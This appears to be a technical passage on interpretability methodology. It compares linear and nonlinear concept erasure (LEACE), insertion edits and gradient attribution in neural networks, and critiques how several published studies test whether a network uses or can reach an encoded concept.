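The first two rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the others come from Simai and colleagues. The two papers may have used different probes, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

The code isn't an activation, so it has to pass through the decoder before it can go back into the network. The decoder also needs a value for the concept, and a researcher could supply the same value for every input. If the code were independent of the concept, the decoded activations would not vary with the input's original value, and they would resemble the activations of real inputs that have the supplied value. This would combine erasure with insertion and avoid the unnatural averages that LEACE produces.

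In their experiment on text generation, Simai and colleagues did something else, because repeatedly replacing whole activations lets reconstruction errors build up. They edited the final activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)]

where β sets the strength. With β = 1, the average toxicity of the text fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to the unedited model, went from 3.44 to 3.81. Adding a fixed vector gave a similar toxicity of 0.076 with a perplexity of 4.03. This shows that the decoder can steer a running model, but it is not an erasure, because h′ still contains the original h and whatever it carried about toxicity. The edit also came after the last layer, so no later layer could have rebuilt anything.

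### Is a general nonlinear eraser possible?

*LEACE* conjectures that it is intractable to hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Its evidence is that erasers fitted with one kernel worked poorly against classifiers that used other kernels. It also suggests that erasing a concept may be at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and a researcher who can't decrypt it would not know what to remove.

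The newer methods do not refute this conjecture, because their success has been measured only against particular probes and the theorem for the autoencoder assumes independence. But they suggest that the worst case is a poor guide to concepts such as gender in BERT, where an eraser can bring strong probes close to chance accuracy while preserving most of the information about profession. The conjecture covers all nonlinear classifiers, but in an experiment on a network, the concept only has to be hidden from functions that the later layers can compute.

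Nonlinear erasure is also harder to verify. Researchers can check a linear erasure by comparing the class means on new data. No comparably simple calculation shows that two distributions over hundreds of dimensions are identical, so researchers usually rely on showing that a new probe fails, though a stronger probe might succeed. A sensible minimum is to use probes at least as expressive as the part of the network that follows the edit, and to train them on all the tokens this part can read.

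## Unused or unreachable: reading an erasure that changes nothing

If tests on fresh data confirm that LEACE has removed a concept at one place in a network but the output stays the same, the concept may be unreachable from there or merely unused on these inputs. An unused concept may start to affect the output on other inputs, but an unreachable one will not. Erasure alone usually can't distinguish the two cases, because it moves each activation only part of the way towards another value of the concept.

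### Distance moved and slope of the output

For a two-class concept, we can write the LEACE edit as

h′ = h − a(h)c, where a(h) = w·(h − μ)/(w·c)

The edit always moves h along c, the covariance with the concept, and a(h) sets how far. Let F be a number we measure at the output, such as the log-probability of the right word. Its gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast F changes with each entry of h, so for a small move

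F(h′) − F(h) ≈ −a(h) × (c·∇F(h))

The output barely changes if the edit hardly moved the activation or if the output is flat along c. Showing that the edit removed substantial variation rules out the first explanation, which leaves the second.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call the average of this first-order change over inputs an edit's *attribution*. In one of their examples, a smaller edit had a larger effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the sparse-autoencoder feature ranked first by a statistical method barely changed this, while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter the size. Across four models, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change for 91% to 97% of the deletions that had an effect, while a linear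 probe did so for only 17% to 35%.

LEACE can change individual outputs without changing their average. The edit leaves the mean activation unchanged, so a(h) averages zero, and the average change in F is roughly minus the covariance between a(h) and the slope. That covariance is zero if the slope is the same everywhere. For example, if x is −1 or 1 equally often and F = 3x, erasing x changes every output by 3, but the average output is 0 before and after. A null result should therefore be based on the change for each input, or on a loss or accuracy that compares each output with its correct answer.

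A zero slope at h doesn't make a concept unreachable, because the output may respond further along. Consider the path

h(t) = h − t·a(h)c

Setting t = 0 leaves the activation unedited, and t = 1 gives LEACE. With two equally common classes, t = 2 moves a typical activation to the other class's average, which is the swap that *MidSteer* uses. The concept is unreachable along c if F stays constant from t = 0 to t = 2 on every kind of input, but an erasure checks only the midpoint, t = 1.

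How well the slope predicts a full-sized change depends on the network. Guo and colleagues found that the slope matched the effect of small steps almost exactly. When they pushed a feature by as much as its largest natural activation, it still nearly always gave the right sign. At five times that distance, the prediction was off by more than half for most features.

Measuring the gradient takes little compute and can serve as a first check of whether a network can reach a concept. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the squared gradient of a model's loss lies in the directions a concept's probe uses. They compared this with the share expected for a random subspace of the same rank, then subtracted the result for a probe trained on arbitrary labels. For part of speech in Pythia-1B, the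 measure peaked early in training and then fell but stayed positive, although probes could still recover part of speech well.

Wang and colleagues warn against citing their measure as evidence that a model uses a concept. One reason, which follows from the formula above, is that a steep slope has little effect if natural activations hardly vary in that direction.

### Linear readers, gates and thresholds

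Suppose the rest of the network depends on h only through one linear score, u·h, whose covariance with the concept is u·c. Erasure changes the score by −a(h)(u·c), and writing in the other class's average changes it by a multiple of u·c, so each edit has an effect exactly when u·c is nonzero. In this linear case, "unused" and "unreachable along c" are therefore equivalent, and erasure is enough to test for both. *LEACE* proves the related result that after erasure every linear score has zero covariance with the concept.

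A gate, such as a layer that responds to tense only in questions, breaks this equivalence, because on statements neither edit has an effect.

An erasure can also change nothing when the network uses the concept through a threshold, because an edit that leaves the value on the same side of the threshold has no effect. Accuracy can hide an effect in the same way, since it changes only when a prediction changes, so the output scores or the loss are worth measuring as well.

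If a network combines copies of a concept with a threshold, erasing one copy may not change the output, because the remaining copy may be enough to cross the threshold. With a linear readout such as x₁ + x₂, where both terms hold the concept, erasing either one changes the output.

### Two networks that look the same under erasure

Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let two token positions each hold the value of Z. Network A outputs 1 if either position's value exceeds 0.75, and 0 otherwise. Network B applies the same threshold to the second position only. Both networks always output Z.

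With a single number at the first position, LEACE replaces it with its mean, 0.5. When Z is 0, the pair becomes (0.5, 0) and both networks still output 0. When Z is 1, it becomes (0.5, 1) and both still output 1. Other edits separate them:

| Edit | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the first value | no change | no change |
| Erase the second value | no change | always outputs 0 |
| Erase both values | always outputs 0 | always outputs 0 |
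| Write 1 at the first position when Z = 0 | output becomes 1 | no change |
| Write 0 at the first position when Z = 1 | no change | no change |

The first position is reachable in A but not in B, and only the fourth edit shows this difference. A researcher who inserted 0 but never 1 would miss it. A researcher who relied on gradients would also miss it, because A's output is flat everywhere except at exactly 0.75.

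A also shows why a claim that a concept is "unused" has to specify where in the network it is unused. Erasing either copy alone changes nothing, so neither is used on its own, but A fails when both are erased.

The null result in A depends on how common each class is. If Z were 1 for 80% of inputs, LEACE would write 0.8 at the first position. That exceeds the threshold, so A would output 1 for every input. The erasure would in effect set Z to 1, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that A needs the first copy.

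Observing A and B on real inputs can't distinguish them, because they agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only pairs that occur. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Natural activations show how a network responds only along the directions in which they vary. If an edit moves activations, on average, outside those directions, no statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can determine the edit's effect without further assumptions about the network. Writing 1 at the first position is such an edit, because it produces (1, 0). It shows what A can respond to, but that pair never occurs in practice.

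### Positions the output does not read

In a transformer, an edit at one token position can affect a prediction at another only through later attention. An edit made after the last attention step can't affect that prediction, however accurately a probe can decode the concept at the edited position.

Before that step, the effect depends on the attention weights. An attention head adds a sum of the form Σᵢ αᵢVhᵢ to the predicting position, where V is a matrix and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If the weights stay fixed, erasing the concept at position i changes this sum by

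−αᵢ·a(hᵢ)·Vc

With a weight of 0.01, only 1% of the change gets through. If V maps c to zero, none of it does. The edit may also change the weights, because they depend on the activations.

In the bracket networks that Sharma and colleagues trained, when the model processes a closing bracket, the second attention layer puts about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opening bracket. An erasure at any other position would barely change what the closing bracket receives through that layer, unless it redirected the attention.

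Someone who looks for a concept at one position can also miss its effect at another. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features that Guo and colleagues selected affected the output, even though a probe on the final position predicted that deleting them would change little or nothing. Nearly all these features were inactive at the final position and affected the output from earlier positions.

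The layer at which a concept is erased also matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) located the layers that respond to an inserted vector by adding it at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, leaving every other change in place. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late, around blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. Most of the layers in between had apparently passed the vector along without turning it into anything that could sustain the effect. If a model first depends on a concept that late, an early erasure leaves many layers in which the concept can be rebuilt before it is used.

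### Pairing erasure with insertion

These examples suggest a procedure that tests for use and reach at the same place:

1. Fit LEACE on one set of inputs. On another set, compare the class means, fit a new probe, and record the mean squared change.
2. Run the network with the erasure and measure the change in its scores or loss for each input, along with accuracy.
3. At the same place, add the difference between the class means to move each activation to the other class. Do this in both directions, and include kinds of input that the first test left out.
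4. Repeat both edits along directions unrelated to the concept, matching the rank and the mean squared change.
5. As a positive control, apply the same edits where the output must depend on the concept, or to another concept that the task clearly requires.

Without the positive control, a null result might mean only that the measure was too coarse to detect an effect. The random edits need to be matched separately for steps 2 and 3, because with balanced classes the insertion typically moves an activation twice as far along c as the erasure does.

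Adding a difference in means also shifts anything correlated with the concept. The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues offers an alternative, because its decoder receives the concept's value separately. They prove that decoding with a different value gives exactly the activation that the same input would have had with that value. The proof needs the same ideal conditions as their erasure theorem, plus an assumption about everything else in the input.

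An example shows why they need the extra assumption. Suppose the only other property is profession, with nurses and doctors equally common among women and men. The code could be 0 for female nurses and male doctors, and 1 for everyone else. This code is independent of gender, and the code and gender together identify the profession. But decoding a female nurse's code as male gives a male doctor. If nurses made up 60% of both groups, this code would no longer be independent of gender, so training for independence would rule it out. For discrete properties, the assumption holds whenever every value has a different probability.

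### Four combinations of results

| Erasure | Insertion | Most likely reading | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output changes | Output changes as predicted | The concept is used here | Both edits altered something correlated with it |
| Output changes | No change | Unclear, since a used concept is also reachable | The erasure did general damage, or the insertion went in only one direction |
| No change | Output changes | The concept is reachable but unused on these inputs, or a copy suffices | The insertion took an unnatural path, or later layers rebuilt what the erasure removed |
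| No change | No change | The concept is unreachable from here along c | A gate was closed, other copies prevailed, or the measure was too coarse |

When both edits change the output and the insertion changes it in the predicted direction, general damage is an unlikely explanation. A correlated feature with the same effect on the output could still produce this result.

A threshold can explain why erasing a value changes the output when writing a new one appears not to. Suppose a third network outputs 1 only if both positions exceed 0.75. Erasing the first value turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. Writing 1 at the first position when Z is 0 gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Writing 0 when Z is 1 does change the output, so a researcher who tries both directions will find that writing has an effect too.

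*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar split in language models that encode causal direction but fail to express it in their Yes/No answers. Deleting one direction removed 96% of a measured difference in how the model treated paired prompts. Deleting a sham or random direction did not have this effect, nor did erasing the label with LEACE. Yet replacing the coordinate along the effective direction with a more commonsense-like value had no detectable effect on the Yes/No answer, while injecting the whole hidden state from a matched commonsense item flipped it.

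The two tests measured different outputs, so the direction may affect the comparison between prompts but not be enough to change an answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* rightly limits its null result for the swap to that sample size and size of push. The LEACE result suggests the direction's effect didn't come from linear information about the erased label.

If inserting the concept changes the output but erasing it doesn't, the next step is to erase it everywhere the network holds a copy. If the network was relying on a backup copy, as network A did, the output will then change. If the output still doesn't change, the network probably doesn't use the concept on these inputs. In that case, the insertion may have worked through a path that real inputs never activate, as in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues.

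The hardest case to interpret is when neither erasing nor writing the concept changes the output, because unreachability is a claim about every input. Suppose three positions each hold a copy of Z and the network outputs the majority value. When Z is 0, writing 1 at one position gives (1, 0, 0), and the output is still 0. Neither edit has an effect at any single position, although the network depends entirely on the three together. Editing all the copies at once guards against this error, and testing varied inputs guards against a gate that blocks the concept only on some inputs. To be certain, one would have to prove from the weights that later computation does not depend on c.

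### Bracket transformers

Sharma and colleagues found that their networks encode depth without using it, but they based this on deletions with no matching insertion. Their main networks had two layers and read strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They also tested distance, meaning how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. The table shows how accuracy on distant bracket pairs changed when they deleted either the distance probe's directions or random directions from a 64-number activation.

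| Directions deleted | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

The random deletions show that the output responds to edits at this place. But they matched the probe deletions only in rank, so the distance directions may have carried too little variation for deleting them to matter. Sharma and colleagues also didn't fit new probes after the deletions, so distance and depth may have remained readable along other directions.

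Another result from Sharma and colleagues suggests that the method can miss a concept the network needs. A probe read the type of the innermost open bracket from the residual stream with 100% accuracy. The network needs this type to choose the right closing bracket, and its output layer receives only the residual stream. Yet deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy far less than blocking the attention link that fetches the type. They take this as a sign that the attention pattern carries the information. It seems more likely that the erasure was incomplete, which is also a reason to doubt the null result for depth.

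The location of the edit may explain more. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the final block but don't explicitly say which layer they edited. If they edited that same output, the deletion came after the last attention step, so it couldn't have affected the attention link.

Removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, cut attention to the matching bracket by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. No random control was reported for this edit, and its effect was measured on attention, not accuracy. But blocking the link entirely cut accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link, so such large falls in attention would probably have reduced accuracy too. The directions therefore seem to be reachable before the last attention step, and perhaps used there.

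Accuracy on distant pairs is also a poor measure of whether the network uses depth, because it tests which type of bracket the network closes, and depth matters for whether a bracket closes at all. In the generated strings, a closing bracket is certain at maximum depth. At most other depths its probability is 1 in 21, because each of the 20 opening brackets is as likely as the closing one. A better test would erase depth and check whether the network starts to predict opening brackets at maximum depth.

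### A failed push and a successful patch

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is to leave, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. When asked directly, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small chat model, picked the right person in 25% of the "promised" sentences. A linear probe picked the right person in 90.3% of them.

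Adding the concept's direction at several strengths, from −5 to 5, corrected none of 18 wrong answers and made none of 14 right answers on the "told" type wrong. The direction came from either the probe's weights or the difference in means. Replacing the whole activation at three token positions worked better. Activations from sentences the model had answered correctly corrected more wrong answers than activations from sentences it had answered wrongly, by 37 percentage points at layer 26, whereas the best probe was at layer 16.

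Lu and colleagues conclude that the output depends on a different direction from the probe's, and that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later. In the two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the layer with the best probe. This is suggestive, but several features of the experiment weaken the comparison between the push and the patch.

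They applied the push at the probe's layer, but the patch succeeded ten layers later. Pushing along a direction fitted at layer 26 would show whether the failure came from the direction or from the layer. They also didn't base the push's strength on the natural gap between classes. At strengths of 3 or more, the push biased the model towards one answer position whatever the sentence, so it was large enough to disturb the model, but we don't know how it compares with a natural change.

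In the successful patch, each source sentence had the same type as its target (a "promised" sentence was paired with another "promised" sentence), so this patch didn't insert a different value of the concept either. It may have transferred something else that made the answer right, such as a weaker preference for the nearest name.

The probe for this model is doubtful. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs absent from the training data, accuracy on the "promised" type fell by at least 30 points in every model except the largest, Qwen3-14B. The direction in this small model may therefore have encoded particular verbs instead of who leaves. Because the experiment included no erasure and no refitted probe, we can't tell whether the concept was unreachable at layer 16 or the push did not act on it.

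### A signal just below a threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network in which they knew where the signal was. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis. Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to keep its output for B near zero while leaving the compression step fixed, so the compressed activation still contained B.

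The output for B is max(0, score), and the training pushed the score below zero. Suppose the score is 0.5m − 0.6, where m is the strength of B and is at most 1. The score is then at most −0.1, so the output stays at 0 whether a researcher erases B or writes it in at full strength. By the definition used here, B is unreachable for this output. But raising the constant from −0.6 to −0.1 would give an output of 0.4 with B at full strength.

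Samanta and colleagues made this kind of change by restoring one constant to its earlier value. Across 100 networks, the output's AUROC for detecting B rose from 0.505 to 0.815. Unreachability therefore depends on the network's present weights, and a little further training could make the concept reachable.

They also checked whether the recovered output followed B, which is useful for any insertion. Replacing the clipped score with its absolute value made the output larger too, but the output responded more to A than to B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. If they had tested only inputs containing B, this would have looked like a recovery.

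Samanta and colleagues used LEACE only as a comparison, on networks from before the suppression. It reduced detection of B to chance, but it also raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044 because the two features share an axis. They had generated A and B independently, so an output can change after erasure without using the erased concept, even when the features are uncorrelated in the data.

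When they also trained the compression step, the network stopped supplying most of the signal. B's contribution to the activation shrank from 0.200 to 0.002, and restoring the constant no longer helped. A linear probe's AUROC fell almost to chance, at 0.511, although a nonlinear probe still scored 0.722.

### What published studies leave out

The table compares these experiments with the procedure above. It also includes the astronomy study in which Zhang and colleagues used LEACE to erase the spatial extent of galaxies.

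| Study | Erasure | New probe after erasure | Insertion of another value | Control edits | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Probe directions | No | No | Random, matched in rank | Blocked attention link |
| Lu and colleagues | None | No | Push not scaled to natural variation | Patches from wrongly answered sentences | Patch at a later layer |
| Samanta and colleagues | LEACE, as a comparison only | Output tested instead | No, a constant restored instead | Inputs without B | Weights and constant restored |
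| Zhang and colleagues | LEACE | Yes | In the images, not the activations | Shuffled labels | Changed images |

None of them seems to have run every step with LEACE. Jiang's work on Parity comes closest to a complete test. It combined erasure, refitted probes, random controls and patching from inputs with a different label, on a concept the networks had to use. However, Jiang erased with INLP, and the refitted probes often stayed above chance.

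The lack of an insertion test also limits large surveys. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* reports 199 cases in which a decodable feature failed an erasure test. Some of these features may be unreachable at the edited layer, while others may be backups that would matter on different recordings. For a two-class concept, checking for this difference takes little extra work once LEACE has been fitted, because the fit supplies both c and a(h), and the swap at t = 2 takes one more run of the network.
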